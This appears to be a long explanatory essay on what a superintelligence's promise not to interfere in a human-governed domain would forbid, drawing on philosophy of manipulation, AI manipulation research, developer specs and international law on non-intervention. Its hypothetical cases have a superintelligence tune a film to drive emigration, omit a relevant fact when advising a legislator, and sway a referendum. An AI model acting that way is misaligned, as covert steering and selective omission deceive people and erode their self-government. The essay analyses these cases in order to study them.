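# What Counts as Interference When a Superintelligence Borders a Human-Governed Domain

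## What would a promise of non-interference by a superintelligence have to settle?

A promise of non-interference is a promise to leave another party's affairs alone, such as states make to weaker neighbors and parents make to grown children. It is harder to define when it comes from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks, including persuasion. Suppose such an AI exists and has promised not to interfere in a neighboring human-governed domain, meaning a territory or society in which humans make the collective decisions. Before anyone can judge whether the AI keeps its promise, someone has to work out what the promise forbids. It plainly forbids invasion, but it is much less clear whether the AI may answer a question truthfully or keep a medicine to itself.

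No AI is a superintelligence yet in late 2026. The strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has helped settle some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Methods for aligning and monitoring these models are still imperfect.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes a related kind of promise, in which the United States would write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers define how their AI should behave. In the most ambitious version, every American AI system would refuse to help violate another state's sovereignty, so the government could not use its AI that way even if it wanted to. The paper acknowledges that training sometimes fails to produce the behavior the document describes. The proposal can draw on treaties such as the UN Charter for an idea of what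 sovereignty is, but the Charter's drafters had in mind states run by human officials, and it is an open question how far their idea applies to a superintelligent neighbor.

### A domain of one million people

Take a domain of one million people, with an elected parliament, its own schools and hospitals, and about 600,000 voters. The superintelligence runs everything on the far side of the border. "Border" here covers every channel, physical or informational, through which the superintelligence could affect the domain, so it takes in radio signals and travelers' stories as well as roads and ports. The AI has promised not to interfere, and it sends no soldiers and makes no threats. Six situations test what the promise means:

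- The million people know that the superintelligence exists, and nothing else from it reaches them.
- Its advertisements of a better life are visible from inside the domain.
- People send it questions, and it answers them.
- It trades with them, for instance machine parts for grain.
- Information leaks out unplanned, as when a traveler comes home with the design of a better battery.
- It holds a cure for a disease that kills 2,000 people in the domain every year, and it does not share the cure.

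In the case of mere existence, the AI does nothing toward the domain, but life there may still change a good deal. In the case of the cure, the patients object that the AI has stayed out, whereas the usual complaint is that it has interfered.

### The terms, on a smaller scale

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from an example about a family. A woman has inherited her mother's house and must decide whether to sell it. Her older brother, a property lawyer, lives next door and has promised to stay out of the decision.

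Influence is any effect on what people believe, want or do, whether intended or not. If the brother repaints his own house and hers starts to look shabby to her, he has influenced her. Steering is choosing what to do or say based on which human decision it will bring about. He steers if he mentions the price of roof repairs over dinner because he has worked out that this will make her sell. If he were only grumbling about his own roof, the same remark would be influence without steering, and she could not tell the difference by listening.

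Persuasion is an open attempt to change someone's beliefs, wants or actions, as when he tells her that she ought to sell and why. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing, deceiving or exploiting a person's judgment, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Most accounts would include inventing a rival buyer, and probably also always raising the subject late in the evening, when she is tired and grieving. Coercion is pressure that leaves a person or state no acceptable choice but to comply. He would be coercing her if she owed him more than she could repay and he threatened to call in the loan unless she sold.

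Now suppose that he never mentions the loan. She still watches what she says to him. She is under domination, which means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, even if the other never uses it. The philosopher Philip Pettit built a theory of freedom on this idea, and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies it to superintelligence. The paper argues that legislators keep an independent central bank's power in check because they can change its mandate and occasionally do. A human institution might have a formal right to override a superintelligence but no practical capacity to do so. Where the gap in capability is itself the source of the domination, reforming institutions, the usual remedy, would not remove it. If that is right, the million people would live under domination even if the AI kept its promise for a century.

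To decide whether someone has interfered, we compare what actually happened with another course of events, called the baseline. Suppose a brother used to lend his sister his car and has stopped. He has made her life harder if the baseline is last year, when he still lent it, but he has done nothing to her if the baseline is a life in which he never lent it.

Interference is influence that a promise of non-interference forbids. The brother's promise surely covers both the threat about the loan and the invented buyer. The two of them have probably never discussed whether it covers the remark about the roof. They can leave that vague because neither can predict the other very well.

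### Earlier versions of the question

In *What I Think, If Not Why* (December 2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, pictured a good superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, then fades into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and finally vanishes when nobody needs it. He presented this as his own guess, which he had no business programming into an AI. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that many people would see building such an AI as an act of war against them, however impartial its values. Yudkowsky replied that one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy, or treat "I choose not to control you" as a form of control. This is a good reply to the charge of tyranny but a weaker one to the charge of domination, since an AI that could end self-government at any time still holds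 that power even if it declines to use it.

A few weeks later, in *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky described a human wish "not to be optimized too hard by an outside agent". A human helper cannot foresee or control enough to settle every part of another person's future. People have almost no experience of care across a large gap in intelligence. The closest example is parents caring for children. Parents cannot predict the future or manage their children in fine detail, yet some help so much that their children never become strong. Yudkowsky argued that help can go wrong either by cutting the link between a person's choices and the outcome, or by becoming so trusted that people stop using their own strength.

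His tentative solution was a world with improved rules, stable and simple enough for people to learn and exploit. He observed that people pray to gods but not to gravity, because gravity does not adapt itself to individuals. One reader answered that the rules people would want might be so complicated that only an intelligence could run them, in which case everyone would still be living under an alien mind, though a friendly one.

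The idea of a protected border also entered the discussion through bargaining theory. *«Boundaries», Part 1*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), grouped together the cell membrane, the skin, the garden fence, the computer firewall and the national border as layers that separate a living system from its surroundings. Manners protect some of these layers. An employee who wants to hug his boss asks first. Information alone can also intrude, so a man with violent thoughts about a friend keeps quiet about them to spare the friend a sense of threat. Critch's main argument was that a person can refuse a bad deal only if there is somewhere to walk away to, and that the refusal means little if the other side can reach in and make that place worse. That place is home for most people and the domain for the million people, who could safely say no if they had a promise of non-interference. Critch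 also thought the risk of human extinction from AI depended largely on whether such boundaries hold.

The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple made the idea part of a safety plan in December 2022. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* says he aimed to defend "the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which he thought far less ambitious than teaching an AI all human values. He has since answered a reader's list of specific cases. The compilation also quotes an explanation that the plan would protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer occurs inside a person's boundary. For the same reason, the plan may well not help the 2,000 patients in the domain.

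In January 2026, the economist Jakub Growiec argued that humanity's deepest goals include a refusal to lose control, so even a bloodless and well-meant takeover could be a dystopia. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel was more hopeful that month. *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) suggests that engineers could probably design a superintelligence to be humble, like a professor who knows far more about Kant than the students do but still allows that a student may be right. Such an AI might offer information and present both sides of an argument fairly, and it would reject manipulation. Schwitzgebel also imagined a Daoist superintelligence that regards people much as a nature lover regards wild animals, and lets life take its course even when that is painful. A commenter, Jared Harris, warned that this attitude could become invisible management, leaving people to believe that they had done everything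 themselves, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree.

### Why no simple line works

A superintelligence could not keep a promise to avoid all influence on the million people, because knowing that it exists changes what they do. Some give up research that it could finish quickly, others emigrate or start a religion, and parliament spends most of its time discussing it. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay *Devil's Offers* counted even the unwanted awareness of interference as "interference in its own right", and by similar reasoning, merely knowing that the superintelligence exists might count too. The AI could avoid this effect only by hiding, but that would also interfere with people's judgment, because it would deceive them about the most important fact of their situation.

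Two arguments favor a less strict standard. Vladimir Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, pointed out that people obey the laws of physics completely, yet physics does not coerce their will. On this view, a world shaped by a superintelligence need not take decisions away from weaker minds. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* similarly argues that reaching a decision remains a person's own work, and remains necessary, when a superintelligence is present. Both arguments seem right that a superintelligence's mere existence does not take away people's decisions. They are weaker when the AI considers what people will decide in choosing its effects, because physical laws such as gravity do not do this.

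A promise that forbids only force would permit too much. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that he expects AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him alongside a much stronger claim, that a mind both faster and better than a human one could probably take over a person through a text-only terminal. Persuasion experiments offer some evidence about these claims, but the domain could lose its independence to something far milder. Suppose that the 600,000 voters hold a referendum on self-government and that 51 percent would vote to keep it. That is a margin of 12,000 votes, so persuading 6,001 people, about one voter in a hundred, to change sides would reverse the result. Nobody would have used force, and each of the 6,001 could sincerely say they had thought the matter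 over.

Forbidding only steering is a middle course that depends on the AI's reasons for acting, so it permits accidental effects. It would allow the unplanned leak but prohibit an advertisement that the AI had tuned to the referendum. This distinction is hard to apply to a superintelligence, which may foresee what each possible sentence will lead to. Suppose one true answer would lead parliament to build a dam and another, equally true, would lead it to drop the plan. The AI must send one of them or stay silent, and it can foresee the effect of silence too. The brother next door can grumble about his roof innocently, but it is unclear whether a mind with that much foresight can do the same.

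The promise would also have to settle whether omissions count as interference. A commenter on the boundaries compilation imagined an AI that automates the entire economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run their civilization, and then stops all maintenance. People would die even though the AI had respected everyone's boundaries. The compiler answered that if the AI had agreed to support people, breaking that agreement would be a kind of theft. That answer works for trade, where there is an agreement to break, but it doesn't help the patients who need the cure, because the AI promised them only that it would leave them alone.

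The promise would need a rule for the border, and three candidates cover most of the options. An information blackout lets nothing from the superintelligence reach the people of the domain. Consent-gated contact allows contact only when those people ask for it or agree to it. Open exchange lets information, goods and people cross freely and forbids only force and fraud. Under open exchange, the AI's part in the referendum would be interference only if its way of winning over those 6,001 voters counted as fraud rather than honest argument.

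## When does influence become manipulation?

Open exchange forbids fraud, and most people would want it to forbid manipulation too, which requires defining manipulation. With some detail added, the examples of the advertisement and the answered question are good tests of the definitions philosophers have proposed.

Suppose the advertisement is a film of life across the border, shown on a screen that people in the domain can see from home. Every scene is real, but the superintelligence tested many versions and kept the one that led the most viewers to apply to leave. Suppose also that a member of parliament asks the superintelligence whether the domain should build a dam. It thinks so, and gives her three true reasons. It does not mention that a similar dam failed forty years ago, because it expects her to give that failure too much weight.

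### Definitions and the cases that trouble them

*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), sorts most definitions of manipulation into three families. The first defines it as influence that bypasses the target's reason. This fits subliminal advertising as people commonly imagine it, where a flashed message makes someone buy a drink without any thought. But taken literally, the definition misses most everyday manipulation. A teenager who nags for a phone leaves the parent's reasoning intact and may even depend on it. Expanding the definition to cover every non-rational influence makes it too broad. Graphic smoking warnings may tell smokers nothing new, and a good suit at an interview is poor evidence of what the applicant is like day to day, yet few people would call either manipulation.

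A popular fix is to say that manipulation escapes conscious attention. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The person must be unaware of the influence and unable to discover it easily, even by looking. This explains why putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria seems more manipulative than posting a nutrition label, though both are meant to help people eat a better lunch.

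But some manipulation is done openly. The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows the case of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She cancels, even though she may see exactly what he is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts to hide the influence. Klenk objects that the same act would then stop being manipulation whenever the victim saw through it. His objection is strong if we are judging the father, but weaker if we want to know whether Janice made up her own mind.

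The second family ties manipulation to trickery. Shakespeare's Iago fits this account because he leads Othello into false beliefs and unjustified jealousy. The third family, which ties manipulation to pressure, works best for nagging and peer pressure, which involve no trick. An early account of this kind describes a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient, still unconvinced, takes it to stay on good terms with him. Pressure cannot explain Iago, who works by insinuation, and most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

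Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases but leaves it unclear why both count as manipulation. Noggle proposes that both produce mistakes. The tricked person ends up with a faulty belief or feeling, and the pressured person gives in against their better judgment.

Klenk instead defines manipulation by the manipulator's attitude. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method shows that person any reasons for it. Janice's father fits this definition if he chose guilt because it works, whether or not she noticed. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness but in *Rethinking Manipulation* prefers "indifference", because the older word made manipulators sound lazy when many of them scheme with great care. The definition is very broad. A parent who gets a toddler into a coat by making it a game is a manipulator,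 and a mugger may be one too, since Klenk allows that coercion can be a kind of manipulation. Klenk can accept this breadth because manipulation, so defined, is often permissible. A promise to avoid all of it would therefore rule out much harmless behavior.

Some philosophers have given up on defining manipulation. Shlomo Cohen argues that influences resemble clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp line between what is manipulation and what isn't. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we need only ask which feature of an influence provoked the complaint and whether that feature is a problem. The drafters of a non-interference promise could follow her suggestion and list the features of influence that the promise forbids.

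### The film and the dam

The definitions give quite different verdicts on the two cases.

| Manipulation is... | The film | The answer about the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Only if the images move viewers without any thought on their part | No, she weighs every reason she receives |
| Hidden influence | Probably, unless viewers can find out how the superintelligence picked the scenes | Yes, she cannot see the omission, and it works around a weakness in her judgment |
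| Trickery | Only if the longing it stirs is out of proportion to life across the border | Not by the superintelligence's own standard, since it means to spare her an error |
| Pressure | No | No |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes, it chose the scenes by counting applications to leave | Only if it would have used bad reasons just as readily |

Defenders of the trickery view also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Some say that a manipulator tries to induce what the manipulator regards as a mistake, and others say that it must actually be one. Suppose the superintelligence is wrong and the old failure matters a great deal. The member of parliament then has a lopsided picture that the superintelligence sincerely thinks is accurate, so its answer is manipulative only under the second test.

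The remedy also depends on the definition. If the problem is that the influence is hidden, the superintelligence could publish how it tested the film. That would not help if the problem is indifference, because the superintelligence would still have picked the scenes for their effect.

The superintelligence might argue in both cases that anything it says will influence people. Surgeons face this problem on a small scale. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a 90 percent survival rate than one with a 10 percent fatality rate, and the surgeon has to mention one figure first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the analogy of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who uses the crowding to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, the superintelligence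 isn't justified in steering people just because some influence is unavoidable.

### Measuring manipulation by an AI

Several of these definitions depend on motives, and an AI's motives are not obvious. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) therefore breaks manipulation into incentives, intent, covertness and harm, which researchers could try to measure separately.

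An AI has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and checking whether any path from the AI's actions to its reward runs through a person's beliefs or wants. Such a path does not show that the AI manipulates anyone, because the AI may not have trained enough to exploit it. In principle, an AI could also manipulate people without an incentive, since one with random settings might do so by chance.

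Carroll and colleagues define intent in a way that does not require a humanlike mind: a system intends an effect if we can understand it as planning how its behavior will serve some objective. One test is whether the system had alternatives and whether its action was at least as good as any of them, given its goals and its picture of the world. Another is to change the circumstances and check whether the system adapts to keep its influence over the person. The first test is hard to run on a language model because nobody can directly read its goals or its picture of the world, and researchers have not agreed on how much planning counts as intent. An AI's concepts might also differ so much from ours that we would not recognize its plan as one to change anyone's mind.

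Covertness seems easier to establish because researchers could ask people what they noticed, although people are often wrong about how a system works, and asking can prompt them to say they noticed something. It is also unclear how much people would need to know for the influence not to be covert. A viewer may realize that the film is an advertisement without knowing how the superintelligence selected its scenes. Carroll and colleagues still think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because they regard influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. By that reasoning Janice's father coerced her, which seems too strong.

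To measure harm, someone must judge whether the person would have been better off without the influence. This requires estimating how the person would have changed anyway and deciding which changes are bad, and both steps are contentious when the changes are political. But a definition of manipulation that leaves out harm can be too broad. If all intentional influence is manipulation, then a program that picks math exercises to help students learn is manipulating them.

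The film clearly meets the test for intent, because the superintelligence chose it for its effect. The people of the domain would disagree with one another about whether it harms viewers who emigrate and end up happier.

### Can true reasons wrong someone?

You can manipulate people by telling them only true things. Carroll and colleagues mention keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes, which leaves a false impression of the danger. A more surprising claim is that you can wrong someone even by giving them sound reasons.

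Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that offering reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of another person's ability to decide, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is theirs. In the earlier example of the woman who inherited her mother's house, her brother might give her ten sound reasons to sell because he doubts that she would think of them herself. She may decide better as a result. But Tsai argues that in some decisions, part of what matters is "having one's choice count as 'one's own'", and her choice now owes a lot to him.

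*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), a reply to Tsai, accepts that rational persuasion can be disrespectful but disputes the reason. Tsai thinks the wrong lies in undermining the value of the person's life, while the reply argues that it lies in acting against the person's will. The difference matters if the brother thinks highly of his sister's judgment but keeps arguing after she has asked him to stop. He shows no distrust, yet he is plainly acting against her will. The reply seems the better guide to a promise of non-interference, which is largely about what the other side has agreed to. Noggle thinks that someone who keeps offering rational arguments after the listener has made clear they are unwelcome is being excessive but not manipulative. If that is right, a superintelligence that argued well where nobody had asked it to could interfere without manipulating anyone.

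Others think Tsai wrongly blames rational persuasion. Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, objects that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion, which makes it weak evidence against persuasion that meets the ideal. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, argues that Tsai's examples depend on factors other than the giving of reasons. Galley adds that persuasion can go wrong when the persuader offers reasons but leaves no room to argue back. A superintelligence might find this hard to avoid, since few people could argue back even if it spoke politely.

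Galley argues that staying silent can be paternalistic too. In Galley's example, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation meets a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He says nothing because he thinks she is incapable of weighing the evidence. A superintelligence that kept quiet because it thought humans could not follow its reasons would be open to the same criticism.

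The answer about the dam is close to what *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) calls rational manipulation. The persuader sincerely believes a conclusion and thinks it justified, but deliberately leaves out a fact that the listener might take as important evidence against it, for fear that the fact will mislead. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. In Breakey's example, Anna argues for abortion rights but doesn't tell Bob facts about fetal development that she thinks he would misread.

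Breakey argues that Anna wrongs Bob even if her conclusion is true, because Bob has not agreed to a discussion on those terms and because she substitutes her reasoning for his on a judgment that was his to make. Even if she reasons better than he does, that would not give her the right to govern his thoughts. Breakey does allow a persuader who is short of time to cover only the most important points. That excuse no longer applies in long or repeated discussions, so a superintelligence that could answer questions all day could rarely use it.

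Whether influence counts as manipulation can depend on what people expect. They expect a salesperson to give one side, so they can discount the pitch or look elsewhere. If everyone knows the film is an advertisement, it is easier to excuse by this standard than the answer, because the member of parliament took the superintelligence for an honest adviser. Targeting could still make the film objectionable. The philosopher Thomas Mitchell argues that choosing who sees which arguments can mislead people even if the communicator uses only rational persuasion. That might happen if nurses saw only the hospitals across the border and farmers saw only the farms.

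### What present rules forbid

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques in some circumstances. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This summary follows the draft that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, which *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) quotes. The final law of 2024 keeps the draft's main elements.

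Neither the film nor the answer clearly meets all these conditions. Both use only truths, and it is uncertain whether losing a referendum on self-government, or building a dam on good advice, would count as significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. Franklin and colleagues noticed another gap in the draft, which protected people's behavior but not their preferences. An AI could change what people want, for example with a film that slowly made them tire of their own society, and escape the rule because the harmful behavior came much later.

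Developers' own rules are stricter about what an AI leaves out. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Appeals to emotion must be accurate and relevant, and influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing is a warning sign. That test is close to the hidden-influence definition, and it would count against the answer about the dam. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and lists concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as ways of doing so. The superintelligence did conceal a relevant fact. It could reply that its only agenda was to help the member of parliament reach the right answer, and whether it broke the rule would then depend on whether that aim was hers or its own.

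## What does international law count as interference across a border?

The EU's ban and the developers' rules mostly protect individual people. An older rule in international law, the principle of non-intervention, protects whole societies by forbidding one state to intervene in another's affairs. The human-governed domain might not be a state, and the superintelligence is not an ordinary state, but anyone drafting the promise would probably start from this rule. States have argued about it for almost a century, often because of radio, television and leaflets, which raise much the same problem as a film that people can see from across the border.

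### Free choices and coercion

States of the Americas first put the rule against intervention into a treaty in 1933, when they signed the Montevideo Convention. Until then, the United States had claimed a right to intervene in Latin America to protect its citizens and collect debts. Under the convention, no state had a right to intervene in another's internal or external affairs, with or without coercion. *The New Chinese Doctrine of Non-Intervention* (Seppänen and Smith, 2025) explains that Western states later pressed for a coercion requirement to limit a rule that countries of the Global South wanted to keep broad.

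The UN General Assembly adopted the fullest statement of the rule in 1970, in the Friendly Relations Declaration. The declaration forbids intervention "for any reason whatever", including armed force, support for subversive groups, and economic or political measures that coerce a state into giving up the exercise of its sovereign rights. Read literally, its wording on measures meant to secure "advantages of any kind" would outlaw ordinary diplomacy, which usually seeks some advantage.

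The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, set out the present rule against intervention in 1986. Nicaragua had sued the United States for arming and training the contras, rebels who were fighting its government. The Court held that the rule is part of customary law and binds all states, and that an intervention is unlawful if it meets two conditions. It must concern something the state has a right to decide freely, such as its political, economic, social and cultural system or its foreign policy. It must also use coercion, which the Court called "the very essence" of a prohibited intervention. American support for the contras met both conditions. Wheatley (2019) points out in *Regulating the Frontiers of Hybrid-Warfare* that the Court did not consider whether that support had succeeded, so a failed attempt at coercion also breaks the rule.

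In the domain, most important decisions would meet the condition about free choice. Bayer (2025), in *From Non-Intervention to Positive Obligations*, notes that the protected area shrinks as states sign treaties, because a matter that international law regulates is no longer the state's business alone. But elections and the choice of a political system are still protected. The domain may have no treaty with the superintelligence beyond the promise itself, so the referendum, the schools and the dam would all be protected. Whether the AI had intervened would then depend almost entirely on what counts as coercion.

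The Court also ruled on conduct that resembles the cure and the trade in machine parts. It held that strictly humanitarian aid to people in another country, whatever their politics, is not unlawful intervention. The aid must aim to relieve suffering and must go to everyone in need, not only to the contras and their dependents. By this standard, the superintelligence could send its cure to all the patients in the domain, but could not limit it to those who opposed self-government.

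The United States had ended economic aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90 percent and, in 1985, imposed a full trade embargo. The Court did not regard any of this as a breach of non-intervention, because a state may stop trading when it likes unless it has agreed to continue. The embargo was still unlawful, because it violated a 1956 commercial treaty between the two countries. On the Court's reasoning about non-intervention, the superintelligence could stop selling machine parts to the domain at any time without intervening in it. That is hard to accept if the domain's farms have come to depend on those parts and nobody else makes them.

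### Radio and satellite television

*International law and the challenge of disinformation* (Smulders, 2026) traces the ban on subversive propaganda (foreign messages intended to stir up revolt or strife) back to the French Revolution. Radio made the problem more urgent because governments could now speak directly to people in other countries. In 1936, members of the League of Nations agreed on a broadcasting convention that required each party to stop broadcasts from its territory that incited people elsewhere to war or to acts against their country's internal order or security. The convention also banned false news, and its ban on incitement to war covered private speakers as well as governments.

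The convention took effect in 1938 and had 22 parties when the Second World War began. Germany, Italy and Japan, which all ran large propaganda campaigns, never joined. The United States stayed out on free-speech grounds, and the Soviet Union ratified only in 1983. Between 1982 and 1985 the Netherlands, France, Australia and the United Kingdom withdrew. The convention was still in force for 29 states in 2013, but it had done little to restrain the broadcasters that worried its drafters.

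The Soviet Union began jamming Western radio stations in the late 1940s by transmitting noise on their frequencies, and did not stop completely until 1988. Soviet officials regarded the broadcasts as interference in their country's affairs. Western governments thought the jamming was the real interference, because it stopped people from hearing what they had chosen to hear, and the UN General Assembly condemned jamming in 1950. A superintelligence and the domain's parliament could easily have the same quarrel if parliament objected that it never agreed to the screen and the AI replied that viewers enjoy the film.

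Satellites raised the possibility of broadcasting television directly from one country into homes in another. In 1982 the General Assembly adopted principles for such broadcasts in resolution 37/92. A state planning a service should first notify the countries meant to receive it and promptly consult any that ask. It should then begin only on the basis of agreements or arrangements. Under the principles, unavoidable overspill of a signal into a neighboring country is a technical matter for the rules on radio frequencies. The resolution is not binding. It passed by 107 votes to 13, with the United States and several of its allies voting against it.

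The opponents mainly objected that information should flow freely. Under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, everyone may seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers", and a duty to reach an agreement with the receiving government could give that government a veto over what its citizens watch. The objection is powerful when the government is a dictatorship. It is weaker for the domain, which has an elected parliament, although a majority there could still vote to keep the minority from watching. The objection also depends on a foreign station being one source among many, which may not be true of a superintelligence.

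### Can persuasion be coercion?

States and lawyers still disagree about whether propaganda can be coercive without a threat, though the usual view is that it rarely is. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, defines coercion as an act designed to deprive another state of its freedom of choice, and distinguishes it from persuasion, criticism, public diplomacy and propaganda. If that is right, almost nothing the superintelligence could say to the domain would count as intervention.

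Wheatley argues that coercion means leaving someone no choice, and that it can act on the will, the body or the mind. A gunman who demands your money or your life coerces your will. Someone who grabs your hand and forces it to sign a document coerces your body. The equivalent against a state is secretly changing the vote count so that its election commission unknowingly announces the wrong winner. Brainwashing coerces the mind, as does gaslighting, which makes a victim doubt her own sanity. A state could do something similar to a whole population with a sustained campaign that mixes truth and lies until people can no longer make a meaningful choice.

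A single lie would not amount to coercion. Wheatley imagines a foreign intelligence agency that forges a video of a President Jones committing sexual crimes, hoping that he will lose an election. The video manipulates voters, but they still make their own decision, though on false information. Wheatley also reports wide agreement that a state may give another state's citizens facts, including facts about their own government. But lawyers have regarded an open call for revolution as unlawful since the eighteenth century, whether or not anyone revolts.

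In 2023, the lawyer Marko Milanovic reached a broad account of coercion in a different way, by separating extortion from control. Extortion is threatening or harming another state to make its leaders change a decision. Control is taking away the other state's ability to carry out its own choices, even if its leaders feel no pressure. Smulders quotes an example from Milanovic and Michael Schmitt, the editor of the *Tallinn Manual*, in which a foreign state falsely announces during a pandemic that a hospital has stopped taking COVID-19 patients. They consider the lie coercive if it is designed to make part of the government's crisis plan fail, and it does. The lie has much the same effect as cutting the hospital's phone line. This reasoning less clearly covers a campaign that persuades the public to want a different plan.

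In *Disinformation in cyberspace*, Pijpers (2025) applies the rule to Operation Doppelgänger, in which Russian operators copied the websites of newspapers and magazines such as *La Repubblica* and *Le Point* and used the copies to weaken support for Ukraine. Pijpers concludes that, if Russia was responsible, the operation violated the sovereignty of the countries it targeted by interfering with their political independence. But he doubts that it was coercive, because French and German voters still had a choice. Such activity could become coercive if it surged during an election.

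Pijpers also describes a reading under which the operation would count as intervention. The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is a separate binding rule in cyberspace. Without that rule, non-intervention has to cover more kinds of hostile conduct, so coercion might have to include taking away a state's control over its affairs as well as its freedom of choice. Anyone drafting a promise would face a similar trade-off. If they banned deception separately, they could define coercion narrowly.

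Governments disagree about when disinformation counts as coercion. Bayer reports that Germany would count electoral disinformation only if it led to serious destabilization, such as riots. Austria may require only that the state change its behavior involuntarily. It gives the example of a campaign of false corruption stories that brings down a government. Costa Rica goes furthest and would include coordinated campaigns that mislead voters about an election or its candidates. A coordinated campaign built around the forged video could therefore be unlawful in Costa Rica's view but lawful in Germany's if it caused no serious destabilization.

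Bayer prefers a test under which politically motivated conduct is coercive if it has the same effect as force. Smulders argues that disinformation can be coercive because it undermines or bypasses people's own decision-making. I expect either test to cover more conduct than Wheatley's, since neither requires that the victim have no choice left.

But the superintelligence has told no lies, so its film would probably pass all these tests except perhaps Bayer's. The answer about the dam is a harder case because the superintelligence left out the earlier dam failure, and Pijpers counts leaving out essential facts as misleading people. He also requires an intent to deceive, though, and the superintelligence could say it was trying to prevent a mistake.

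### China's broader version

China's government takes a much wider view of interference. In 2022 Britain expanded a visa scheme that made it easier for some Hong Kong residents to move to Britain. The Chinese embassy in London called this gross interference and a serious breach of international law, though no one had threatened Hong Kong. The superintelligence's film similarly invites people to leave the domain.

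Seppänen and Smith argue that such complaints amount to a new doctrine, in which the lawfulness of an act depends on who is interfering with whom, in what context and for what purpose. China has accepted World Trade Organization rulings on its censorship but rejected recommendations on it from a UN human rights review. It called the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize for the dissident Liu Xiaobo an interference with its "judicial sovereignty". It then imposed new controls on Norwegian salmon, and Norway's share of China's salmon imports fell from over 80 percent to 25 percent.

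Seppänen and Smith think the vagueness of international law invites China's approach to interference, which can look hypocritical. Whether an offer or a threat is coercive depends on how much freedom the state was entitled to expect, and international law has no settled answer to that. They expect Western governments to find China's approach tempting too, because covert influence on elections often involves no obvious coercion.

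They also have two good objections to it. The same rules are supposed to bind all states, so an act should not become lawful because of who commits it. A rule that shields "internal affairs" too broadly can also protect atrocities. In the 1990s, China described the genocide in Rwanda and the ethnic cleansing in Srebrenica as domestic affairs.

The objection about equal rules is weaker against a promise than against a law, because a promise binds only the party that makes it. The superintelligence could reasonably promise to avoid things that a human neighbor would be free to do. But the worry about atrocities remains, because a very broad promise might require the superintelligence to say nothing if the domain's government began killing some of its own people.

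### Loudspeakers and balloons in Korea

The border between North and South Korea is probably the closest parallel to a domain whose inhabitants can hear its neighbor. For decades each side has aimed loudspeakers at the other and sent leaflets across. The South's loudspeakers have broadcast news, weather forecasts and pop music. In August 2015 the two armies exchanged fire after the South resumed its broadcasts, and in April 2018 the two leaders agreed to stop the loudspeaker broadcasts and leaflets along the border.

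That agreement did not last. In 2024 the North sent balloons full of rubbish across the border, the South turned its loudspeakers back on, and the North replied with howling and grinding noises that kept South Korean villagers awake. President Lee Jae-myung switched off the South's loudspeakers on June 11, 2025, a week after taking office, and the North's noise soon stopped. The South began taking its loudspeakers down that August.

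Under the Nicaragua test, the South's broadcasts clearly concerned a matter the North may decide freely, its political system. But weather reports and pop songs don't coerce anyone, and accurate news is generally allowed, whatever effect it has on listeners. A call to overthrow the government would be unlawful even if every fact in it were true. The North's noise carried no message, but it may be closer to coercion than the songs were. If it was meant to make life so unpleasant for the villagers that Seoul would stop broadcasting, it resembles what Milanovic calls extortion.

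The 2018 agreement avoided these difficulties by naming loudspeakers and leaflets. Neither side had to prove that a broadcast song was coercive to show that the other had broken the agreement. A superintelligence's promise could also name particular acts, but it would need a general rule to cover methods that no human had thought of.

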